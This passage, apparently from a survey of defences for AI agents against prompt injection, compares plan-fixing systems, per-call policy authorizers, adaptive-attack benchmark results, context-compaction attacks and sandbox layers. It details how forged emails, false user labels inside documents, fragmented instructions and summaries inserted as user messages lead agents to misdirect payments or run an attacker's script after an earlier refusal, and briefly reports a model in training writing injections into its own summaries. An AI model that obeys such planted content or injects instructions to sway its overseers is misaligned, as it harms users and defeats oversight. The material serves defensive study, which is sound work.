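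The limits also need to refer to specific operations on a site. On WASP, an older benchmark of attacks on web agents, COBRA first had only a list of allowed sites, and all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded. With a description of each site's operations, it blocked all 14, but few sites publish such descriptions. COBRA also can't check a price that appears on the screen but not in the request, or determine whether the text of a comment is harmful.

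### How many tasks need a changing plan

The case for fixing the plan depends on how often the right actions can be known in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that, for an email and calendar assistant, the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for these defences to be tasks that must act on untrusted content.

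Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final response works for all the data the agent might find. They count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, along with 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. That is about 20 of the 97 tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore seem to be right about office work, but their claim doesn't hold for banking.

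However, the definition is too broad for this dispute. It includes a request to create a calendar event if an email proposes a meeting, which a fixed plan can handle with one "if". A fixed plan fails when the data specifies the actions themselves, as when a user asks an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks are like this, and FIDES blocks many of them because it treats the agent as untrusted once the agent has read the file. Costa and colleagues regard those failures as correct behaviour. A user who wrote the file would probably disagree, but the agent can't tell that user's file from one that an attacker has edited.

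Fixing the control flow in advance reduces task completion more when agents work through a screen. Zingrillo and colleagues gave agents up to five attempts at each of 361 desktop tasks. Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. These are relative drops of about a quarter and two-fifths, and they occurred mainly because the planner hadn't anticipated what would appear on the screen.

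Letting the planner revise the plan could recover some of those tasks, but any information it receives also gives the attacker some influence. FIDES can limit this influence by restricting the form of an answer. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit, so it can select between at most two continuations, and n such answers can select among at most 2ⁿ. An attacker who controlled ten answers could therefore select among up to 1,024 paths, all made of steps the planner chose. Free text has no such limit and can contain instructions. But even one bit can be harmful, since it is enough for the false rent waiver.

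It is unclear how much revising the plan would help under these restrictions. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need them. Foerster and colleagues compared a version of FIDES with their version of CaMeL on 60 screen tasks. FIDES completed 33.3% of the tasks on the first attempt and 66.7% with five attempts, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL. FIDES sent the whole history to the planner at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

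## Checking each action against a policy

An agent that fixes its steps in advance fails some tasks because it can't react to what it finds. Another approach lets the agent plan freely, with every email and web page in its context. An authorizer outside the agent checks each tool call against a policy just before it runs, and allows or refuses it. A forged email may still lead the agent to propose a transfer to a stranger, but the bank receives the request only if the authorizer allows it.

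### Control-flow integrity in ordinary programs

Attackers have long tried to redirect ordinary programs. An attacker who sends a program more data than it has room for may overwrite the address of the code the program will run next. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Control-Flow Integrity* that a program should only be able to follow the edges of a graph computed before it starts.

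Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination, so software can check them before the program runs. For jumps whose destination the program computes at run time, Abadi and colleagues put a label at every valid destination and add a check before the jump. In their example, a sorting routine calls either a "less than" or a "greater than" function. Both functions have the same label, and the routine jumps only to code that begins with it. An attacker who has overwritten the comparison function's address can swap one comparison for the other but can't make the routine run anything else. This holds even if the attacker can change all of the program's data.

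Like this design, an authorizer for agents is separate from the data that the attacker can change, and it checks each action against an explicit record of what is allowed.

The control-flow graph doesn't carry over to agents. A program's machine code contains every jump the program can make, but an agent can call any tool after any other, and the right sequence depends on the user's request. Usually another model has to work out the permitted actions from that request, which is written in English, and it may get them wrong.

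A policy that checks only the order of actions can also miss attacks that change their arguments. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent attacks that stay within the allowed graph, including some that exploit how a program reads its arguments. Agents are especially exposed to such attacks, because a rent payment to a stranger follows the same edges as one to the landlord.

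*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that ranks the parts of a prompt by authority and looks for known attack phrases in the lower-ranked parts. In a test set written by its designers, the filter intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. However, it checks only wording and never examines tool calls. The designers took the name from control-flow integrity, which they call an inspiration rather than a theory they could transfer directly.

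### A policy written from the request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write the policy as a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow emails only to a certain address. If no rule matches a call, Progent blocks it and returns an error, so that the agent can adjust and continue the task.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool result. Since a tool result may be hostile, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

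A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change that only narrows the agent's permissions takes effect automatically. A change that expands them needs approval, and the developer can send such requests to a person, grant them all or deny them all. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether a change narrows or expands permissions, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

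The policy for the rent payment might develop as follows if the landlord's saved account is 4471 and the developer has capped rent payments at $1,300.

| Event | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to pay the rent | Allow `search_mail` if sender = landlord, and `find_payee` if name = landlord | First policy |
| A forged email gives account 9902 | Allow `transfer` if to = 9902 | Expansion, which the user refuses |
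| The bank's records give account 4471 | Allow `transfer` if to = 4471 and amount ≤ 1,300 | Expansion, which the user approves |
| The transfer goes through | Remove the `transfer` rule | Narrowing, which takes effect automatically |

This policy also enforces the order of the two steps, because the transfer rule appears only after the payee lookup. A developer could avoid the approval request by allowing transfers from the start and adding the account number later, but the policy would then permit transfers to any account until the lookup.

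In their overview, Shi and colleagues call an update an expansion if the new set of allowed calls is strictly larger. This definition leaves unclear whether an update that replaces one permitted account with another counts as an expansion. It must count as one for the guarantee to hold, because it permits a call that Progent previously blocked.

Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so asking a person for it each time wouldn't be a great burden there.

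The guarantee covers only changes to the policy, so a rule that was too permissive from the start stays that way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's security depends heavily on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead the model that updates the policies to loosen them. The approval step guards against this loosening only if the approver recognises a bad request. The authorizer should keep its own copy of the user's request, because the user's words may be lost in a long session.

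### Expected trajectories and task alignment

DRIFT, a system from 2025, comes closer to the original idea of a graph computed beforehand. As Qu and colleagues describe it, a planner reads the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tools that should complete it, along with a checklist for their parameters. A second model, the validator, checks for departures from this plan, and DRIFT can block them. A third component removes instructions that conflict with the user's request from the agent's memory.

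For the rent payment, the planner would list a mail search, a payee lookup and a transfer, and the checklist would require the transfer to use the account from the lookup. If the agent proposed to forward the user's bank statements, the validator would have to decide whether this extra call was a reasonable response to something the agent had found. Control-flow integrity in an ordinary program would stop an unexpected jump. DRIFT is more flexible because it can allow an unplanned call, but its security depends partly on the validator's judgment.

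Task Shield, also from 2025, relies on such judgment throughout. It treats the user's stated goal as trusted and uses a model to check whether each instruction and tool call contributes to that goal. It can block a call that doesn't. This would catch a request to forward bank statements if the email gave no reason for it.

A chained attack supplies reasons that link the attacker's goal to the user's task. Suppose the forged email claims that the landlord's records show a missed payment. The agent might look up last month's transfer, open the statement that shows it, and propose to send the statement as proof to an address in the email. Each step helps settle the rent, so a judge might approve them all. The chained injections that Patlan and colleagues tested often got past Agent-E's planner in the same way.

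A rule that allows email only to the landlord's saved address would block the last step every time, regardless of the reason. If a judge instead refused 95% of such calls and its mistakes were independent, an attacker with ten attempts would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of getting at least one call approved.

Another advantage of rules is that a model can write them from the request alone, before it reads anything by the attacker. A judge, by contrast, evaluates a call whose arguments and apparent purpose may come from the attacker's text. Progent loses part of this advantage when it lets tool results influence policy updates, so updates that expand the policy need approval.

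A judge is still useful for legitimate actions that nobody anticipated. If the landlord's email says the invoice is in an attachment, a judge can allow the agent to open it, while a strict policy would block the call or interrupt the user. The judge could decide whether to allow low-risk actions, while fixed rules protect payments and outgoing messages.

### Where each argument came from

A rule such as "to = 4471" requires the authorizer to have the right value, but often it can specify only where the value should come from. For example, the account number should come from the bank's records, but the amount may come from the landlord's email. CaMeL enforces these requirements with labels inside a fixed program, and several newer systems apply them to agents that choose their steps as they go.

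Prompt Flow Integrity, a 2025 system by Kim, Choi and Lee, belongs to this family. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups it with defences that track where data came from and keep untrusted content from reaching a consequential action. The paper's own system, ROPE, uses an especially simple version of this idea, blocking a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content instead of the user.

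Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, separates three questions about each call. The system, CXI, trusts the user's objective, the policy, recorded approvals and the software that runs the checks. It treats emails, web pages and other text that an attacker could write as writable context, W. Such text can't determine a protected field X, such as a payee, unless trusted code first validates a narrow value D for that particular field:

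W ↛ X unless W → D → X

For the rent payment, the three checks would work as follows:

- Fields: trusted code may take a dollar amount from the email and release it for `amount`. The same release can't authorize `to`, so the email still can't choose the account.
- Effects: if an argument contains something that another system will interpret, such as a database command, the authorizer must approve its exact effect. A plain bank transfer has no such content.
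- Invocation: the agent needs permission for the call itself, which it uses up by making the call. If a forged message falsely reports that the transfer failed, the agent can't use the same permission to pay again.

The invocation check catches the duplicate payment that a list of allowed tools and a rule about their order would both miss. CXI rejects a call by default if any field is unclassified or has an unknown origin. In a test of 400 coding episodes, agents safely completed 231 tasks, or 58%, and Santos-Grueiro observed no call that bypassed any of the three checks. The result covers only whether calls were authorized, so a permitted code change could still be wrong.

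Determining what influenced a field is the hardest part. An agent may copy a tool's name from a trusted list but choose that tool because of an email. CXI counts the choice as influenced by the email even though the text came from the list. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software that monitors only a tool's inputs and outputs can't detect how the model's reasoning turned untrusted text into an argument. A cautious authorizer therefore has to assume influence where there may be none, which can block legitimate work.

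### What provenance costs

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback by switching parts of their system on and off. PACE first freezes the proposed call and matches its arguments against a record of earlier values. A path check then looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action, and an authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that ordinary software has derived from the user's request. These permissions can limit the resource, the arguments, the budget and the time allowed. PACE can block or restrict the call, and it records the outcome before the agent's next step.

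On a selection of AgentDojo cases with Qwen-3.8-27B, the results were:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks, but it also blocked nearly everything else, since most useful tasks involve acting on something the agent has read. The authority check lets the system distinguish a transfer the user requested from one requested only in the email.

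On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the complete system kept attack success between 0% and 8.1% across three 2026 models, even for the most successful group of attacks. Its task completion rate was at most about three percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. But on a subset of AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues note that the subset contains a different mix of tasks, so the small loss on full benchmarks may not apply to every workload.

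The formal guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE than the one tested in the experiments. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it. This recovers useful work but can reopen the path that the path check had closed. PACE's checks use no language model, so they avoid the delay of an extra model call at each step.

Li and colleagues also tested older defences. Progent did well on AgentDojo but not on PASB, another benchmark, where attacks succeeded 62.5% to 80% of the time, compared with 85% to 97.5% without a defence. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded up to 36% of the time on AgentDojo, although its designers had reported no successes among the attacks it was built to stop. The new tests may include attacks outside that scope. Either way, Li and colleagues were evaluating rivals to their own system, so their results are weak grounds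 for ranking the defences.

### Four kinds of integrity

Qu and colleagues offer a way to compare what such defences try to protect. They argue that an agent's actions faithfully reflect the user's intent only if four properties hold:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: values reach only the destinations that their origin permits.
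- Judgment integrity: irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decision.
- Tool integrity: every tool does only what its documentation declares.

The table gives their scoring of five defences. PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove suspected instructions from incoming text, is included for comparison.

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
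| Task Shield | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed for limits in the policy | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |

Qu and colleagues based the scores on their reading of each design, not on experiments. Dawn Song, one of Qu's coauthors, also worked on Progent and PromptArmor. A "partial" score can reflect quite different weaknesses. For instruction integrity, Task Shield gets this score because its judge can make mistakes, and Progent because its policy may permit an action the user never wanted.

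As the judgment column shows, a defence that examines only tool calls can miss attacks that bias an agent's choices. Suppose a user asks an agent to choose between two flats and pay a deposit. Flattering text in one listing might bias the choice, and the resulting payment would break no rule. PromptArmor has a partial score because it may remove an explicit instruction to choose that flat but could easily leave the flattery in place.

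A malicious tool can still do harm after an action passes the policy check. For example, an authorizer can approve a correct transfer, and the transfer tool can then send the account details somewhere else. Preventing this requires limiting what the tool's code can access while it runs.

### Results under adaptive attack

A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks because it happens to recognise their wording. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test for this. It uses a model to revise each attack over six rounds, with only the success rates of previous versions as feedback. The table shows attack success on GPT-4o-mini across 389 AgentDojo cases. PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI are filters that remove suspicious text before the agent reads it.

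| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DRIFT's attack success rate more than doubled but remained far below the filters' rates. Progent's was 7.7% under the adaptive attack, or about five more successful attacks in 389 cases than against DRIFT, so the two were similarly secure here. They differed more in how they affected task completion. Without any attack, DRIFT reduced it by 18 percentage points on this model and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent reduced it by at most seven.

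These rates probably understate what an attacker could achieve against DRIFT and Progent, because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks with one model writing the plans and policies, then measured success with another. They did this to save money.

Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. The rent payment belongs to the middle group, where the user names the action but the agent must find a detail such as the amount. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases where the user specified everything, 63.9% where details were missing, and 87.5% where the user left the action open. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, neither attack succeeded in more than 11% of cases in any group. But when the action was open, Progent and DRIFT often permitted only tools that read data, which would also prevent the agent from completing many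 of the user's tasks.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a hand-written adaptive attack. Progent cut the average attack success rate on banking and Slack tasks from about 39% to 6%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 4% of the time against it. (Office tasks had no successful attacks even without a defence.) The adaptive attack's lower rate suggests that it was less persuasive to the agent, so the result is weak evidence of Progent's strength. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and task completion under attack fell from 45% to 27% across all three settings.

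PACE blocked every attempt in its own adaptive test, which searched for successful attacks on 30 goals outside the user's authority. The same search succeeded on 21 of the 30 goals when there was no defence. Because the test was small, the true success rate of these attacks against PACE could be as high as 11%.

A low attack rate is also less impressive when the agent completes few tasks. On AgentDyn, undefended agents completed 46.7% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 36.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues found that DRIFT reduced both figures to 18.3% and Progent reduced both to below 7%. Li and colleagues found that agents using DRIFT completed only 13% to 30% of AgentDyn tasks on newer models, compared with 63% to 75% for undefended agents. ROPE and PACE preserved much more of the agents' usefulness in the full AgentDyn tests, but each system's designers ran its evaluation.

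## When a summary replaces the conversation

An authorizer that writes its policy from the user's request has to find that request in the conversation. Progent takes it from the position of the latest user message and assumes that the user wrote whatever is there. In a long session, compaction can make this assumption false. When a conversation has nearly filled the model's context, the software around the agent has a model summarize the earlier turns, and the agent continues from the summary. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction*, this happens at 200,000 tokens.

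*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that when the coding agents Claude Code and Codex replace a conversation with a summary, they insert the summary as a user message. The summary can contain details from any document the agent has read, including an attacker's. An authorizer that treats the summary as the user's request may allow a payment the user never asked for.

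### A payment refused and then allowed

Suppose the landlord's account is 4471, and an attacker has forged a notice that gives account 9902.

1. The user tells the agent that the landlord's account is 4471 and asks what the notice says.
2. The authorizer writes a policy for that request, which permits reading but no transfers.
3. The agent reads the notice. If it tried to pay account 9902 now, the authorizer would refuse.
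4. The context fills up, and a model writes a summary that mentions both accounts. The software inserts the summary as a user message.
5. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The authorizer writes a new policy from the text in the user's position, which now includes the summary, and the policy permits a transfer to 9902.
6. The agent also relies on the summary, so it may propose that transfer, and the authorizer lets it through.

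Even if the summary is accurate and records that account 9902 came from the notice, the authorizer treats all of it as the user's instructions.

### What the experiments found

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. Every one inserted the summary as a user message. The Codex result applies only to compaction on the user's own machine. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), Codex uses this local method with other companies' model services, while OpenAI's own servers return the summary in encrypted form. The compaction code of eight more products, including Gemini CLI and Cline, also inserts the summary as a user message.

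To find out whether the position mattered or only the attacker's text, the researchers gave Progent different inputs after the same attacked banking tasks:

| What Progent read as the request | Policy allowed something new | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| A request to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A request to continue, with the summary supplied as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
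| The summary without the attacker's text | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The full summary changed the policy only when it was in the user's position. In a broader test, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it, so Progent gave almost no protection. These tests used GPT-4o-mini as both agent and summarizer, and GPT-4o to write the policies.

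Newer summarizers are much better at detecting injected commands. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the command as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But a notice that only states an account number contains no command to flag.

Fei and colleagues therefore ran sessions like the rent example, with these two newer models writing the summaries. The user stated the landlord's account, the notice gave a different account as plain information, and after compaction the user asked to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it allowed the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). GPT-5.5 allowed it in 189 of 320 cases (59%) when given the same summaries. Neither model allowed that account when it wrote the policy from the user's own messages. An agent running GPT-5.4 mini under policies written from the summary sent the money to the attacker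 in 33 of 80 runs.

A small test in Claude Code with Opus 5.5 gave a similar result. When the notice contained only a bare account field, the policy derived from the summary allowed the attacker's account in four of five sessions. The researchers applied Progent to the summaries afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether Claude Code's own permission checks would have allowed the payment.

The wording of the summary also affects the policy. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini CLI's summarization prompt produced summaries that described the attacker's transfer as blocked, and the policy named the attacker's account in 3 of the 20 banking cases where the summary kept it. OpenHands' prompt produced summaries that listed the transfer as unfinished work, and the policy named the account in 9 of 11 such cases.

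### Why the first policy isn't enough

Progent's own integrations write the initial policy once per session, so a later summary can't change it. Fei and colleagues modified Progent to write a new policy for each request, which made this attack possible.

They had a good reason for the change. In the rent example, the first request only asks what a notice says, so a policy frozen at that point would block the later payment. In 60 two-request sessions with no attack or compaction, the agent completed the second task in 7 (12%) under a frozen policy and in 41 (68%) under a new one. Because of the change, the results don't show that Progent fails in this way as shipped, but an authorizer has to follow the user's later requests to be useful in long sessions.

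A frozen initial policy isn't fully protected either. In 8 of 80 rent sessions, Progent's update from tool results added a payment to the attacker's account before any compaction. Progent's approval step could catch such a change, though.

### Two limits on what an authorizer can know

If the summary omits the attacker's account number, the policy is very unlikely to contain it by chance. Fei and colleagues prove that a policy of at most L characters names an identifier that its author hasn't seen with probability at most

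L² × 2^(−h)

where h is the identifier's min-entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess. With h bits of min-entropy, even the best single guess is right with probability at most 2^(−h). A policy of L characters contains at most L² different strings of consecutive characters, and each is in effect one guess. For a 2,000-character policy and a random 18-digit account number, the bound is 2,000² × 10^(−18), or 4 in 10^12. The number must be long and random for this to help. For a four-digit account such as 9902, the formula gives 400, which rules nothing out.

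In the experiments, 918 of 1,472 summaries dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies contained it. But a policy that doesn't restrict the recipient can still allow a payment to the attacker. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries that had dropped the attacker's account, 78 would have allowed the attacker's transfer. Telling the summarizer to leave out account numbers is therefore a poor defence. When a prompt told it to do so, the policy still allowed the transfer in 41% of banking cases.

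If the summary does keep the account, the authorizer may have to judge whether the notice is genuine. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts the account from a legitimate notice, and p_A the probability that it accepts the account from a forged one. If the authorizer sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote what, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L is the probability distribution of everything the system reads when the notice is legitimate, and P_A is the distribution when the notice is forged. TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they never overlap. The authorizer's decision depends only on what the system reads, so its acceptance rates for legitimate and forged notices can't differ by more than this distance.

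At a distance of 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forgeries. If the attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly, the distance is zero and the system accepts both equally often. A better model or prompt might get closer to this limit but can't get past it. A forgery that contains an injected command is easier to catch because landlords rarely write instructions to a tenant's AI agent.

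The bound limits only the difference between the two rates, so it doesn't make the 91% inevitable. An authorizer could refuse every account that comes from a notice and allow only the one the user gave. To do that reliably, it has to distinguish the user's words from other text.

### Carrying the user's words across

Fei and colleagues propose a witnessed-request gate, which gives the agent and the authorizer different inputs. The agent can still read the summary, while the authorizer receives only the user's messages and any tool output that the developer has chosen to trust. For a session with no trusted tools, it works as follows:

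1. When a user message arrives, the software computes a MAC, the kind of keyed code that can also protect a checkpoint. The code covers the text, its origin, the session and a running number.
2. At compaction, trusted software copies the user's messages word for word and computes a second code over the complete, ordered list.
3. Before the authorizer writes a new policy, the gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages.
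4. If everything matches, the gate passes the user's messages to the authorizer. If any check fails, the authorizer installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

Each check stops a different kind of tampering. Suppose an attacker has hijacked the agent, and the software reads old messages back from a file the agent can edit. Without the individual codes, the attacker could add a message in the user's name. Without the order check, the attacker could replay an old payment request. Without the count, the attacker could remove the user's latest message, such as one cancelling this month's payment.

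As long as an attacker can't access the keys and counters, the authorizer receives either exactly what the user wrote or nothing. The attacker can therefore block the agent's work but can't influence the policy.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate by re-running 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes:

| Policy written from | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
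| The summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| The user's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| The user's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| The user's messages, through the gate | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| The request, with no compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |

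With the gate, none of the 40 attacks succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. The true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, and only seven attacks had succeeded without the gate. The one attack that succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages had also succeeded in the run without compaction.

Moving the summary to a tool result did about as well as the gate in this test. The gate's advantage is clearer in the rent sessions. "Pay this month's rent" doesn't specify an account, so policies written from that message alone never restricted who could be paid. The gate also supplied the earlier message containing the landlord's account, and the resulting policies blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

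The researchers also ran eight adaptive attacks on the gate's records, each on 76 banking transcripts. In all 608 trials, the gate passed on either exactly the user's messages or nothing. The checks took at most 0.4 milliseconds per request. The researchers tested the gate on replayed sessions and haven't yet built it into a production agent.

### What vendors have changed

OpenAI has made a similar change to Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews actions with side effects. Updates on 31 August and 15 October 2026 keep the user's messages apart from the compacted history and attribute the summary to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested versions before and after the October update by adding a payment request, falsely attributed to the user, to a saved summary. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments to the attacker, and the later one approved none.

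They also built their own filter based on OpenAI's rule. It worked as well as the gate while the messages stayed inside one running program, but it accepted messages replayed from a file the agent could edit. They tested only this imitation, so Codex itself might behave differently. The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, describes a similar separation, which keeps summaries quoted as earlier context, apart from the current request.

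Keeping the summary separate is useful even when there is no attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report of a summary that presented the assistant's plan as something the user had authorized. They also cite a September 2026 report from OpenAI of a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries.

### When the user leaves the value to a document

If the user asks the agent to make whatever change the notice describes, the gate can't determine the right account. The user's messages don't contain the new account number, and their codes are the same whether the landlord or an attacker wrote the notice. The limit on text-only systems therefore still applies to the notice.

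In sessions of this kind, policies written from the user's messages mostly refused the account given in the notice. GPT-4o never allowed it, and GPT-5.5 allowed it in 8 of 80 cases. Refusing it is safe, but would also block a landlord's genuine change of account. To allow only genuine changes, the system would have to authenticate the notice's source, perhaps through a digital signature, or have the user confirm the number. Santos-Grueiro proposes a separate check on protected fields, which could stop the notice from determining the payee but couldn't show who wrote the notice.

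The gate also counts anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words.

### Forged approvals in the summary

The gate protects only the policy. The agent still acts on the summary, and some coding agents have no separate authorizer. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) studied agents that turn the whole conversation into a single plain text before summarizing it and label each message with its author. These agents don't neutralize similar labels inside documents. An attacker can add a false user label to a web page, followed by an approval the user never gave, and the summary may record the approval as genuine.

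This happened in 87% to 100% of runs on pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands, five coding agents that work this way. It never happened on Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code or Continue, which store each message's author in a separate field. Codex resists this attack but still inserts the finished summary as a user message when it compacts locally, so protecting the summarizer's input doesn't ensure that the software handles its output safely.

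In a live test, pi running GPT-5.6 Luna inspected a setup script from the attacker's website and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the script in three of the six sessions with a forged approval. In six matching sessions without the forged approval, it ran the script before compaction in one and still refused after compaction in the other five. The sample is small, but it shows that compaction can undo a refusal. In a separate test, the conversation included the agent's detailed security review, which usually survived in the summary. The agent then ran the script in only 1 of 40 attacked runs.

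The most direct fix is to neutralize false labels before summarizing. When Dabirsiaghi planted the same approval in pi without the label, the share of summaries that attributed it to the user fell from 87% to 6%. Another defence compares the summary's claims about the user with the user's messages. It caught 77% of the forged approvals and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate claims, but it hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the maintainers of all five affected agents.

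*Safe to Check, Unsafe to Use* (Liu, Zhang and She, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a false label. Dabirsiaghi and Fei et al. explain that the attacker splits a harmful instruction into fragments that are harmless on their own, and the summarizer joins them. For example, one document might give an account number, and another might state that rent goes to the newest account on file. A filter that checks each document before compaction would find nothing to block. The gate should keep the joined instruction out of the policy, but the agent would still read it and could act on it wherever the policy allows it.

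## Sandboxes and isolation

A policy check can approve a harmful call, as it did for the rent payment after compaction. Isolation limits which files, networks and accounts a step can reach if it is hijacked, but it doesn't stop the hijack itself.

### What each layer limits

The rent agent described so far has three tools and runs no code of its own, so an operating-system sandbox would have little to restrict. Suppose the developer also lets it run short programs, perhaps to read invoices in unusual formats. A forged invoice might then lead it to run malicious code. Developers can limit what that code does in several ways:

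- Process and file limits: the operating system stops a program from opening files or controlling processes outside an approved set.
- Container: the program gets its own view of files and processes, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine.
- Virtual machine: the program runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates this as the strongest separation.
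- Network allow-list: the program can connect only to approved addresses.
- Short-lived credentials: the agent gets a token that soon expires and ideally permits only a few operations.

| Layer | Hijack outcome it prevents | Hijack outcome it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Process and file limits | The code reads tax returns elsewhere on the user's computer | The code edits the rent records in the agent's own folder |
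| Container | The code installs a program that starts with the user's computer | The code steals bank statements stored in the container |
| Virtual machine | The code uses a kernel flaw to get out of a container and into the user's computer | The code changes the saved plan inside the virtual machine, and the agent pays twice |
| Network allow-list | The code sends bank statements to the attacker's server | The agent emails the statements through the permitted mail service |
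| Short-lived credentials | A thief uses a stolen bank token next week | The agent pays the thief while the token is valid |

Each layer has had flaws. Rashidi describes "Leaky Vessels", a 2024 flaw in software used to start many containers. It let a specially built container reach the host's files. Running the containers inside a virtual machine would normally have kept the attack from reaching the user's computer.

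The layers also depend on each other. Without network limits, malicious code can send out any secret it can read. Without file limits, it may be able to alter system files and give itself network access.

Developers can also keep credentials away from the agent. In Anthropic's cloud service for Claude Code, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside. Code that steals one of these gets less access than the full token would give. It can still misuse that access for as long as it runs, because the proxy can't verify whether the user wanted a particular request.

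### A transfer through a permitted tool

None of these layers reliably stops the simplest attack on the rent agent. A forged email gives account 9902 instead of the landlord's 4471, and the agent calls the transfer tool with that number. The software connects to the bank, which is on the allow-list, and sends a well-formed request with a valid token. Only the account number differs from last month's request, and the operating system has no record of which account belongs to the landlord.

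A network filter usually can't help either, because the connection is encrypted and the filter checks only the bank's address. Rashidi reviews ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that restricts the web requests themselves. This helps more, since a change to an account has to reach the website as a request, but ceLLMate would still need a rule about which account is allowed.

A narrow credential could include that rule. If the bank issued a token for one payment of at most $1,300 to account 4471, the bank would refuse the forged transfer. The bank would then be enforcing an authorization policy, which would protect the user only if whoever requested the token had the right account number.

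### Separating the agent's contexts

An ordinary agent has the email and the decision to pay in the same context, so a sandbox around programs doesn't separate them. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates them by giving each app its own language model and context. A trusted hub receives the user's request and passes it to the right app. Apps can cooperate only by sending requests in a set format through the hub, with the user's permission.

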